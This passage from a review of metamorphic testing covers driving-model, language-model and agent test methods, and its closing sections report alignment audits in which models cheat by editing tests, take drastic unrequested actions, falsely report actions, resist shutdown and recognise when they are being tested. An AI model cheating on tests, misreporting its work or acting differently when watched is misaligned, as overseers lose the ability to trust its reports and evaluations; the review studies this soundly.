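| 3 | 10.6° | 2,414 | 1,483 | 5,452 | 930 |
| 5 | 13.7° | 330 | 741 | 4,448 | 820 |
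| 10 | 19.4° | 3 | 63 | 2,801 | 597 |

(The paper's text swaps the figures for rain and fog at λ = 5, but its tables agree with each other.)

For simple changes, the same models on the same images make 23,391 errors or 3, depending on λ. At λ = 5, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.05 also increases the count from 95 to 641. Tian and colleagues present λ as a way to balance false alarms against missed errors, but they had no independent evidence for choosing 5, such as how far a car can safely deviate.

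The rule is also more lenient with less accurate models. Epoch's mean squared error was 0.10 and Rambo's was 0.05, so at λ = 5 the rule allowed Epoch to be wrong by up to 17.7 degrees, but Rambo by only 12.5. The error counts are therefore a poor way to compare the models.

Even Chauffeur's mean squared error of 0.06 is doubtful, because the figure is probably a root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the mean squared error. *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* (Du, Guo and Simpson, 2019) reports that the contest ranked models by RMSE. On the contest's test images, always predicting an angle of zero gave an RMSE of 0.2076, or a mean squared error of about 0.043. If both papers use the same scale, a mean squared error of 0.06 would make Chauffeur, which placed third, worse than a model that never turns. The paper also calculates that an RMSE of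 0.0709 would have earned fourth place, which is consistent with an RMSE of 0.06 for third. If 0.06 is the RMSE, the mean squared error is 0.0036, and λ = 5 would allow an error of only 3.4 degrees.

At λ = 5 and ε = 0.03, DeepTest reported 6,339 errors, of which 4,112 came from testing the Rambo model on images with artificial fog. These 4,112 errors are more likely to be repeats of one weakness than separate faults.

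Tian and colleagues inspected the reported errors and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false alarms because the model's angle was safe. The share was higher for simple changes, at 8% (27 of 330). They describe the inspection as subjective and approximate, and it could not reveal errors that the rule had missed. They also report that the mean squared error was 0.41 on images that broke the rule and 0.035 on the corresponding originals. This comparison adds little evidence, because the rule selects images on which the model's angle is far from the driver's.

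DeepTest retrained Epoch on its original training data plus 66% of the images with artificial fog and rain, then tested it on the rest. Its mean squared error fell from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain and from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog. On the unaltered photographs, it fell from 0.10 to 0.09.

Retraining greatly improved Epoch's performance in fog and rain without making it worse on ordinary images. But the same filters produced the fog and rain in both the training and test images, and the photographs came from the same set of driving data. A random split probably puts nearly identical frames in the training and test sets. The result shows that Epoch can learn to handle these filters. Tian and colleagues would have needed photographs of real fog and rain to show that it drives better in bad weather.

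### DeepRoad's generated weather

Artificial weather can produce invalid test images. *DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018, not the Zhang group that surveyed machine learning testing) points out that DeepTest's fog looks like smoke mixed into a dimmed photograph, whereas real fog gets thicker with distance. DeepTest's rain is a set of lines drawn over the image, while real rain also wets the windscreen and blurs the view. When a model steers badly on such an image, a tester can't tell whether the model or the image is at fault.

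DeepRoad generates more realistic weather with a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 frames of heavy snow and 1,000 of hard rain from YouTube videos. To add snow, an encoder compresses a sunny photograph into a list of numbers describing the scene, and a generator turns the list into a snowy picture. Training rewards the generator when the other network classifies its snowy pictures as real. It also penalises the system for changes that remain after a photograph is translated into snow and back, which encourages it to preserve the layout of the road. The method doesn't need photographs of the same road in both sun and snow.

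Unlike DeepTest, DeepRoad needs no human labels. It compares the model's angle on the sunny photograph with its angle on the generated one, and reports an inconsistency if they differ by more than a fixed limit. Zhang and colleagues tested Chauffeur and two other Udacity models, Autumn and Rwightman:

| Weather and model | Over 10° | Over 20° | Over 30° | Over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
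| Snow, Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow, Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain, Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain, Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain, Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

The choice of limit again greatly affects the counts for Chauffeur and Rwightman. Autumn's results in rain are odd, because every inconsistency over 10 degrees is also over 40. Tian and colleagues give 25 degrees as the maximum angle in the Udacity data, so on that scale a difference of 40 would mean steering hard in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because it doesn't use information from earlier frames the way Chauffeur does. The generated images may also be partly responsible. Autumn steers by optical flow, the apparent motion between frames, and if the generator draws rain or snow separately on each frame, it could add false motion.

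DeepRoad measures how much a model's steering changes with the generated weather, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it can measure how robust different models are. This is useful, but a model that always steers straight ahead would have no inconsistencies, like the sine program that always returns 0. A ranking by consistency therefore also needs a measure of accuracy.

The generated images can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the generator may leave out trees or cars. If it removes a parked car that the driver was steering around, the correct steering angle changes and the relation no longer holds. They also acknowledge that they had no good standard for judging realism, so they print examples for readers to judge.

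### Checking the inputs

The published version of DeepRoad adds a check for images that are unlike the training data:

1. It runs each image through VGGNet, a network already trained to recognise objects, and records features of the image's content and texture.
2. It compresses these features to a few numbers (three in the experiment).
3. It measures the image's distance from a random sample of training images and averages the 100 shortest distances.
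4. If the average exceeds a threshold, it rejects the image, so that the car can ask the driver to take over.

The check rejected 100% of rainy images, 85% of snowy ones and 21% of sunny ones, with 600 images of each kind and a threshold of 2.5. Zhang and colleagues describe the rejected sunny images as outliers, but a car that handed control back to the driver for a fifth of ordinary sunny frames would be hard to use.

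The experiment also doesn't show that the check responds to weather. The sunny images came from Udacity, like the training data, while the rainy and snowy ones came from YouTube videos filmed with other cameras on other roads. Sunny YouTube images would have been a suitable control. Zhang and colleagues didn't run the check on their generated images either, so the experiment gives no evidence that the metamorphic tests used valid inputs.

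DeepRoad's metamorphic test counts a change in steering when snow is added to a scene as a possible fault, while its input check treats snow as an input that should be rejected. A developer has to decide whether the car is supposed to drive in snow before interpreting either result.

Some tools check the generated images directly. In *DeepEvolution*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2019) set limits by hand on the size of each kind of change and allowed only one geometric change per image, such as a rotation or a shift. They then rejected any image that differed too much from its original in brightness, contrast and structure. This removes ruined images, but an image can pass the check even though its right answer has changed, as when a small change to a digit turns a 1 into a 7. The check can also reject valid images, because a large change in brightness can leave the right answer unchanged.

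### What a violation proves

In DeepRoad, a violation means that the model's steering angles for the original and generated images differ by more than the limit. If the right angle is the same for both images, at least one of the model's angles is wrong or imprecise. The violation doesn't show which one, and the model may have steered correctly in the generated rain and wrongly in the sunshine. DeepTest avoids this problem by using labels, so a violation there means that the model's angle on the changed image is far from the driver's angle on the original.

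Both conclusions depend on the relation being valid for the case being tested, which is still hard to ensure. *AutoMT* (2025), a tool that uses language models to write relations for driving systems, turned the traffic rule "green means go" into the relation that a car approaching a junction should keep its speed when a green light appears. This is reasonable for a moving car, but a stationary car that obeyed it would never set off, so the tool has to select test cases in which the car is already moving. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) still describes the oracle problem as a major bottleneck in testing driving systems.

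*Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (2024), which applies metamorphic testing to whole driving systems in simulation, points out that relations do not have to be complete or perfect to be useful for testing. That is true if somebody examines the violations and discards the false ones, but much less so if a team reports the number of violations as a measure of safety, because every invalid relation and arbitrary limit then affects the result.

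A violation on a single image also doesn't show that the car would crash. Suppose a car with 2.7 metres between its axles is on a straight road and its front wheels turn 13.7 degrees too far, the error that DeepTest allows for Chauffeur at λ = 5. The car drifts less than 5 centimetres if the error lasts for one metre of travel, but about 4 metres, more than the width of a typical lane, if it lasts for ten. An error that passes DeepTest's rule can therefore be dangerous if it persists, while a much larger one may be harmless if it affects only one frame. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) found that a model with a relatively high prediction error may drive well, so testers have to run the model in a simulator or a car to see how its errors affect driving.

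## Do metamorphic relations work on language models and agents?

A tester can change one word of a text and leave the rest exactly as it was, which is hard to do with the weather in a photograph. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used this to bring metamorphic testing to software that processes language. Their method, CheckList, asks testers to list the skills a model needs, such as coping with negation or place names, and to write up to three types of test for each:

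- A **minimum functionality test** is a set of simple sentences with known answers.
- An **invariance test** changes the input in a way that should leave the answer alone. For example, replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline should not change whether the software rates the tweet as positive or negative.
- A **directional test** changes the input in a way that should move the answer in a known direction. Adding "You are lame." to the tweet should not make its rating more positive.

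Invariance and directional tests are metamorphic relations, so Ribeiro and colleagues could run them on unlabelled tweets. The table gives some failure rates for three commercial services that rate sentiment. The last row is for sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance: change a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
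| Directional: add a negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |
| Minimum functionality: negation at the end | 100% | 90.4% | 100% |

A model can be very consistent and still lack a basic skill. Microsoft's service did best on both metamorphic tests but got all the negation sentences wrong.

Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a controlled study in which 18 people tested a model for two hours. Those given CheckList's list of skills and its templates found 6.2 significant bugs on average, while those given neither found 2.2. But the participants wrote only minimum functionality tests, so the study is not evidence that metamorphic tests help.

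### What half a million tests found

Work on metamorphic testing and language models was sparse until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and has grown quickly since, according to a survey of 93 studies, *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). One of the largest experiments is in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, by Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), who collected 191 relations from earlier papers and built LLMorph, a tool that implements 36 of them. They ran about 561,000 test groups, each containing an original input and at least one altered version, on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. The four tasks were answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two things in a text.

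*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) gives an example from a later model, GPT-4o. A passage explains that glaciers form in an area called a cirque, and the question asks which features glaciers form. The passage doesn't answer this, and the model correctly replied "unknown". When the tool added extra spaces to the input, the model replied "cirque", which violated the relation.

On average, 18% of the groups in the main experiment violated their metamorphic relation. The rate was 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama 3.1 and 21% for Hermes 2. Across tasks, it ranged from 12% for questions about a passage to 32% for naming relations. It varied much more across metamorphic relations, from 0% to 80%.

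Cho and colleagues used data sets with labels, so they could check whether the model's answer to the original input was right:

| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

The relation held in nearly three quarters of the groups where the original answer was wrong (27 of 37). The model often made the same mistake on both versions, which comparing them can't reveal. Cho and colleagues point out that the 11% in the lower left are cases the labels missed. They describe this gain as requiring no human effort, but somebody still has to check which violations are real.

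They did this for a sample of 967 violations and judged 62% to be real faults. They sampled equally from every combination of model, task and relation, so the share of real faults among all the violations a user would see could be higher or lower. For individual relations and tasks, the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%.

The most common cause was an alteration that changed the input too much or too little. One meant to imitate a spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a person might not recognise either. Some relations also suit one task but not another. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" should not alter a label of "positive". That is reasonable if the only labels are positive, neutral and negative. But Cho and colleagues asked for a numerical score, which may rightly go up when "superb" replaces "great".

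Repeating the tests doesn't filter out such mistakes. When Cho and colleagues ran each violating test ten times, 46% of the false alarms caused by bad alterations recurred every time, compared with 21% of the real faults.

The GPT-4 version dates from November 2023 and Llama 3.1 from 2024, so the violation rates are weak evidence about current models. The false alarms matter more today because many of them come from the tests rather than the model. If a newer model makes fewer real mistakes and the tests stay the same, false alarms will make up a larger share of the violations.

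### Why safety tests need relations that demand a change

Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse to help people break into other people's homes, but to help those who are locked out of their own. A tester writes three prompts:

- **Request:** "How do I open my neighbour's front door without a key?"
- **Paraphrase:** "What's the easiest way to unlock the house next door if I don't have a key?"
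- **Changed context:** "How do I open my own front door without a key?"

An invariance relation requires the model to make the same decision on a request and its paraphrase. A directional relation requires the model to refuse the request but help with it when the context changes. The table shows how four hypothetical models would perform.

| How the model decides | Request | Paraphrase | Changed context | Invariance | Directional |
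|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Pass | Fail |
| Helps with everything | Helps | Helps | Helps | Pass | Fail |
| Refuses if it sees "neighbour" | Refuses | Helps | Helps | Fail | Pass |
| Follows the policy | Refuses | Refuses | Helps | Pass | Pass |

A test suite made only of paraphrases would give a perfect score to any model that always makes the same decision, whether that model is useless or dangerous, because paraphrase relations require only that the decision stay the same. The directional relation detects both kinds of model, but only paraphrases detect a model that reacts to a single word.

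The directional relation must also specify which way the decision should change. If it required only a change, a model that helped burglars and refused householders would pass both tests. But specifying "refuse the first, help with the third" means labelling both prompts, so the tester saves labels only on the paraphrases.

People can also disagree about the expected change. Anybody can type "my own front door", so a developer who considers lock-opening instructions too risky would want a refusal in both cases. The expected change depends on what the developer has decided the model should do, so the tester can't determine it by studying the wording.

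### Tests based on a developer's own claims

Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, take the expected behaviour from the developer's own documents. They applied their framework, LEST, to the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5:

1. They identified 56 claims about self-harm, violent content and bias.
2. They judged that an outsider could test 29 of these by prompting the model. Most of the others concerned the model's internal workings or evaluations that outsiders can't repeat.
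3. They looked for relevant prompts in SorryBench, the collection of harmful requests described earlier, and found at least one for 17 of the 29 claims.
4. They decided which claims a failure to refuse would count against. There were 11, and 9 of them had a relevant prompt. An example of a claim that didn't qualify is that models will occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts, since a harmful answer would support it.
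5. They reworded harmful prompts automatically, for example by substituting words, adding an adjective or replacing one social group with another. They ran 1,836 rewordings on both models and looked for cases where a model refused the original but answered the new version.

Both models refused more than 95% of the original prompts. In the about 3,400 tests where the model had refused the original, three automated judges voted on whether it also refused the rewording. They flagged 312 apparent failures (9.1% of the tests). Three researchers then checked each one and confirmed only 19 (0.6%).

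Many of the flagged rewordings were no longer harmful requests. Only 28% of them clearly kept the original intent, compared with 89% of a broader sample of 150 rewordings. This is because a good model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so rewordings that have become harmless are much more likely to look like failures. Suppose 900 of 1,000 rewordings keep the harmful intent and the model answers 2% of them, while 100 lose it and the model answers 60% of those. The tester will see 18 real failures and 60 false ones, so 77% of the apparent failures are false even though 90% of the tests are valid.

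Moshood and colleagues traced the 19 confirmed failures back to the system cards and concluded that the failures contradicted 6 of the 9 claims. The failures are informative, but it is less certain that they contradict the claims. One claim, from a report on a benchmark of questions about social bias, is that Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes declines to answer questions it has enough information to answer, but that this does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs. Moshood and colleagues count a list of ethnic slurs as a counterexample. A developer could reply that the claim was only about the benchmark. The researchers agreed only moderately on which claims a failure to refuse would contradict, with a score of 0.457 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

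The rewording that produced this list also changed more than the group named. In the original, the user asked for slurs they could use against Black people, while in the new version they asked which slurs "will be used" against Asian Americans. An online comment moderator might have a good reason to ask the new version.

LEST's tests all check whether a model's behavior stays the same, but they count only changes from refusing to helping, not the reverse. A model that refused every prompt would have contradicted none of the nine claims.

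Moshood and colleagues also cite a multilingual study, *Safety Evaluation for Large Language Models with Metamorphic Testing* (Xing, Huang and Zhao, 2026). It introduced the LLMSafetyChoice benchmark and defined seven relations for checking whether a model's safety behaviour stays consistent when testers change the input in controlled ways. Testing in several languages makes validation more expensive because the people who check the altered prompts and the answers have to know each language well.

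### Comparing what agents do

An agent's actions matter more than the wording of its final reply. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) therefore defines action metamorphic relations, which change the wording of a task and compare the resulting system states. In one task, the agent has to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for a passenger called Bob, and the database contains one flight for 500 and another for 300. However the tester words the request, the same short program checks after the run that the cheaper flight has a confirmed reservation in Bob's name.

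Formally, if S₀ is the starting state, S is the final state after the original request and S′ is the final state after the reworded one, the relation requires

v(S, S₀) = v(S′, S₀)

where v is 1 if the check passes and 0 if it fails. An agent that never books anything satisfies the relation, because both sides are 0. Gupta avoids this problem by reporting how often the agent succeeded. The check is an ordinary test oracle, and the relation saves the tester from writing a new one for every rewording.

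Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gemini agents succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original wording and 88.1% with heavier changes, which included paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections partway through the request. Each level of change had 160 runs, so the difference is 14 runs. The tasks are few and the models are old, so the result is better evidence that the method works than of how sensitive current agents are to wording.

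Comparing final states has an important advantage over comparing actions. Two agents can reach the same goal safely in different ways, and so can one agent on different runs. But a final state can also hide an unsafe step. Here are three invented runs of the flight task:

| Run | Actions | Bob's booking |
|---|---|---|
| A | Search flights, hold the cheaper one, confirm | Correct |
| B | Check Bob's itinerary, search flights, hold the cheaper one, confirm | Correct |
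| C | Search flights, open another customer's payment details, hold the cheaper one, confirm | Correct |

If the relation requires identical actions, it flags both B and C when comparing them with A, although B is harmless. Gupta's check passes all three. Comparing the whole database would reveal an unwanted second booking, but it would not expose run C, because reading a record doesn't change the database. To catch C, the tester has to check every run against a rule about the steps themselves, such as "never open another customer's records". A metamorphic relation can also require that a paraphrase never lead the agent to use more permissions than the original request did.

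*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary question answering than to agentic work, because the models had no tools and took no actions. The study gave seven models 19 problems in science, mathematics and economics and applied eight relations, including paraphrasing, reordering the facts, and presenting the problem as an exam question or a business task. A program scored each solution by its similarity to a reference solution, and a result counted as stable if the score changed by less than 0.05.

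The share of stable results ranged from 27.0% for gpt-oss-20b to 79.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Hermes-4-70B was better at solving the problems than Qwen3-30B-A3B, with an average score of 0.667 compared with 0.514, but only 50.7% of its results were stable.

De Zarzà and colleagues also report that larger models were less stable than smaller ones in the same family, but their table of stable results shows this only for Qwen3. The larger model had a higher share of stable results in the Hermes family (67.1% versus 50.7%) and the gpt-oss family (64.5% versus 27.0%).

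Several features of the experiment make the differences between models hard to interpret. Each model solved each version of a problem only once, with random sampling on, so some scores would have changed without any rewording. A limit of 1,024 tokens may have cut off longer solutions. The most damaging relation added contrasts with other scenarios or common misconceptions, which de Zarzà and colleagues acknowledge doesn't strictly preserve the meaning. The percentages match 152 comparisons (19 problems times eight relations), so they appear to include this relation and one that left the problem unchanged.

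### Who decides that two texts mean the same?

Similarity scores are a particularly risky way to judge mathematics, because two solutions can share almost all their wording and differ only in the final number. Every metamorphic test on text requires a person or program to judge whether the altered input has the intended meaning and whether the two outputs match. A mistake in either judgement can produce a false violation or hide a real one.

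Cho and colleagues also compared free-text answers by similarity. Two answers counted as the same if they scored above 0.8. For relations that require the answer to change, they counted as different if they scored below 0.4. The team set these limits so that the tool would keep 75% of the real faults in a trial, and accepted losing the other 25%. When models answered questions about a passage, 31% of the false alarms arose because the program failed to match "unknown" with a similar reply that meant the same thing. No such errors occurred when models chose between three fixed answers, so it helps to design tests with outputs that a program can compare exactly.

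Refusing and helping are less distinct than they look, because a model can decline a request and then give part of the information, or agree to help and provide only safe advice. In the LEST experiment, the researchers read the responses to the 135 flagged rewordings that had kept, or might have kept, their harmful intent. They judged that 94 of these responses did not comply, although a majority of the automated judges had labeled each one as complying.

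Comparing two outputs also gives a judge two chances to be wrong. Suppose a judge labels 97% of responses correctly and its mistakes are independent. If a model makes the same decision twice, the two labels will still differ in

2 × 0.97 × 0.03 ≈ 5.8%

of pairs. If the model really changes its decision on 1% of pairs, the tester will see a violation rate of about 6.7%, and only about one violation in seven will be real. A model that changes its decision twice as often will have a rate of about 7.6%. The real difference between the models is a factor of two, but their scores look almost the same.

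Having people check the violations removes most false alarms, but people also disagree with each other. The researchers' agreement on the flagged LEST cases was 0.557 on the same scale as before. Checking violations also can't reveal failures the judge missed, and in both the LEST and LLMorph experiments, people examined only the tests that an automated comparison had flagged.

To estimate how many failures they missed, testers also need to check a random sample of the tests that passed. About 3,100 of the LEST tests passed. If the researchers had read a random 300 of these and found no missed failures, they could have been 95% confident that less than about 1% of the passed tests were missed failures. That would still allow for up to about 31 missed failures, more than the 19 failures they confirmed.

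## Are the failures that test generators find real failures?

When the LEST researchers read the failures their tool had flagged, most turned out to be faults in the tests. Image test generators have the same problem, and software engineers have measured it more thoroughly there. A generator usually starts from an image with a known label, changes it until the classifier gives a different answer, and reports a failure. The report can be false for either of two reasons:

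- **The input is invalid.** Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a person who knows the subject can confidently give it one of the system's labels. A photograph of a car is invalid for a classifier of animals, which will name an animal anyway because it has no other answers to choose from. Similarly, DeepXplore's lighting change turned some digits into almost completely white images.
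- **The right answer has changed.** A generator called Sinvad started from the house number 5 and produced an image that people read as a 1. If the classifier also answers "1", the tool records an error although the classifier is right.

Validity is different from realism. A digitally altered dog can look very unrealistic and still be recognisable as a dog.

### What people saw in the images

Riccio and Tonella ran five generators on classifiers of handwritten digits, house numbers and ImageNet photographs. They asked 220 people recruited online to label the images that had caused unexpected answers or mark them as invalid. Two people judged each image, and the results exclude images whose validity they disagreed on. Each cell gives the share of images that were valid, then the share of valid images that kept their label.

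| Generator and method | Digits | House numbers | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore: changes lighting, adds patches | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz: adds faint noise to pixels | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad: alters an image's compressed form | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations: alters the early layers of an image-generating network | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
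| DeepJanus: bends the strokes of a line drawing | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | Not tested |

Multiplying the two figures gives the share of reported failures that were real. For Sinvad on house numbers, that share was about 8%, even though people recognised 90% of the images as house numbers. Checking only whether the images were valid would have missed nearly all of the false failures.

Some of the labels may have been lost because the original photographs were already hard to read. House numbers are often blurred and surrounded by other digits. The DLFuzz result implies that faint noise turns half of all fives into other digits, which is unlikely. Asking people to label the unaltered photographs as well would have shown how often they misread the originals. The ImageNet figures are also less certain because they come from only 20 images per generator.

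*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of image-generating model using the same search method: variational autoencoders, generative adversarial networks, and diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into an image by removing the noise step by step. The study covered five classification tasks and had 364 human participants.

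With the larger of two step sizes, the generators reported 1,104 failures in total. Human judges found about a third of these images (363) to be valid and to have kept their label. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the total includes images on which the two judges disagreed.

Counting only real failures can change which test generator ranks first. On house numbers, the diffusion model had the most reported failures, with 95, compared with 83 for the adversarial network and 66 for the autoencoder. But only 4 of its failures were real, compared with 15 for the adversarial network and 8 for the autoencoder. The diffusion model did much better on photographs of pizza, where 63 of its 73 reported failures were real.

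### Can software check validity?

Paying two people to look at every image is expensive, so researchers have tried to automate the check. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, 2021) trained a variational autoencoder on the same images as the classifier. An autoencoder rebuilds images less accurately when they are unlike its training images, so their validator rejects any image that it rebuilds too poorly. For digits, they chose the cutoff that best separated real digits from pictures of clothing.

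By this measure, 42% of the tests from three generators were invalid on average, including every test from DeepConcolic. Dola and colleagues also found that invalid tests can inflate coverage. On a small digit classifier with 52 neurons, DeepXplore's first 100 valid tests covered 69.2% of the neurons, and adding its first 100 invalid tests raised coverage to 80.8%.

Across eight networks, three generators and four coverage criteria, the invalid tests achieved at least as much coverage as the valid ones 72% of the time. The figure drops to about 60% without DeepConcolic, which had no valid tests to compare. Coverage still fails to separate valid tests from invalid ones, which adds to the earlier evidence against using it to judge a test suite.

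Riccio and Tonella compared the verdicts of this validator and another, SelfOracle, with people's verdicts. They report 78% agreement on average and call this a good match, but the figure is misleading because people accepted most of the images. A validator that accepted every image would have agreed with people about 88% of the time, averaged the same way.

The validator from Dola and colleagues did worst on DeepXplore's digits. It rejected 65 of the 75 images that people recognised and accepted all 18 that people rejected. Real training digits have a completely black background, so a little grey in the background makes the autoencoder treat a readable digit as unlike the training data. The 42% is therefore better understood as the share of tests that differ from the training images than the share that people would find meaningless.

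On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, including some that people saw as incoherent patches of unrelated things. Photographs vary so much that an autoencoder trained on them can rebuild almost anything. Neither validator checks whether the label has changed.

### Why better models produce more false failures

As with tests on text, false alarms make up a larger share of reported failures when a system makes fewer real mistakes. The effect can be strong when a search keeps changing an input until the system fails, because such a search will usually find a failure, valid or not.

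Riccio and Tonella tested this in an earlier paper, *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020), which introduced DeepJanus. The tool looks for pairs of similar inputs where the system succeeds on one and fails on the other. They ran it on a good and a poor version of two systems:

| System | Valid failures, poor version | Valid failures, good version |
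|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier (84% and 99% accurate) | 82 of 90 | 69 of 90 |
| Lane-keeping car in a simulator | 56 of 229 | 1 of 142 |

People judged the digits. For the roads, Riccio and Tonella used American design guidelines, which set a minimum radius of 47 feet for a bend at the car's speed of 15 miles per hour. The good driving model failed on 141 roads with bends sharper than the guidelines allow, and on one road that exceeded the minimum radius by less than five inches.

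A tester who saw only the totals would know only that the good model had failed 142 times. Riccio and Tonella treat failures outside the valid range as a sign that a system is good enough. This is reasonable if the search also looked thoroughly inside the range, but a search that quickly leaves the range would also find failures outside it.

Testers therefore have to measure the share of false failures again for each new model, even if the generator hasn't changed.

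### How realistic are automated safety tests?

Almost any text is a legitimate input to a chatbot, so validity in Riccio and Tonella's sense rules out very little. For LLM safety tests, it is more useful to ask whether the tested situation could plausibly arise in real use.

Many of these tests now come from Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model, the auditor, writes the user's messages and simulates the results of the tested model's tool calls. Another model then scores the transcript for misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri* says Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

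In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured realism by showing a language model judge one Petri transcript and one real transcript and asking which was real. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the Petri transcript as the real one. If the judge couldn't tell them apart, the rate would be about 50%.

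In 50 audits, the tested model had to fix code that could not pass its tests, and the user had told it not to edit the tests. Giving the auditor material from real deployments raised the win rate from 4.6% for ordinary Petri audits to 32.8%, but did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated. Kissane and colleagues warn that other models and tasks might give different results.

A test's subject can make it look artificial, however well the auditor imitates a real setting. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the same material left the win rate near 0%. When Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts with each other, the judge also tended to mistake those containing harmful requests for tests. So a low win rate doesn't prove that a scenario could never happen.

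In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models with 149 scenario instructions. They had the auditor revise its actions to make them more realistic, and measured the effect on realism and misbehaviour.

| Tested model | Realism win rate, before → after | Average misbehaviour score |
|---|---|---|
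| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | Rose |

The kind of misbehaviour changed too. In the ordinary audits, much of GPT-5.5's score came from drastic, unrequested actions, such as emailing a regulator about wrongdoing when it had no human to consult. The realistic audits rarely created that situation, but in them Sonnet 4.6 was more willing to go along with harm that was part of routine work, and Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it had not performed. So the ordinary audits had exaggerated some problems and missed others.

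But making the audits more realistic also made them drift from their instructions, much as a generated image can change until its label no longer fits. If an audit is meant to test whether a model will conceal a mistake, and revision turns it into an ordinary coding session, good behaviour in that session is little evidence about concealment. The drift was largest for GPT-5.5. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that the gains in realism remained among the scenarios that stayed on their subject.

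*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) has the auditor continue real, harmless coding sessions that are already public. The setting is real until the auditor takes over, but the auditor still has to invent the rest.

The realism win rate needs checking, as the image validators did. Menon (2026), in *Measuring eval awareness: the realism win rate is fragile*, found that judges were more likely to call a transcript realistic if they saw it second. The order changed the win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, and by 7 to 9 points with Opus 4.5. With the order balanced, Sonnet 4.5 still gave Petri transcripts win rates of 28% to 45%, even though it had rated each of them less realistic than every real transcript when scoring transcripts individually. Human judgment is an imperfect standard too, since *Do models know when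 they are being evaluated?* reports that human raters often disagreed about whether a scenario was realistic.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may recognise a test and act differently, whereas an image classifier processed every image the same way, whatever the image was for. Unrealistic tests can therefore change the behaviour that testers are trying to measure, as well as produce failures that would not occur in real use.

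In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could recognise tests. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from. They report the AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5.

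The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. Some of this ability may come from recognising familiar formats, because many of the test transcripts were short questions and answers, while the real ones included many coding sessions. Which model wrote a real transcript also explained 11.25% of the variation in how test-like the judges found it.

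Models may recognise a test when asked but not notice one unprompted, so Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper limit on what models would notice spontaneously. Counting how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning gives a lower limit, since the model may notice a test without mentioning it. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite an earlier study in which some models said they suspected a test in 17% to 21% of audits. Li and colleagues also cite Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.5, which reports that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training.

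The evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour is mixed:

- *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that said they were being tested also refused more often and received higher safety scores.
- *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, from Microsoft Research, altered activations linked to test awareness in open reasoning models. This significantly affected safety behaviour, and the effect differed between models.
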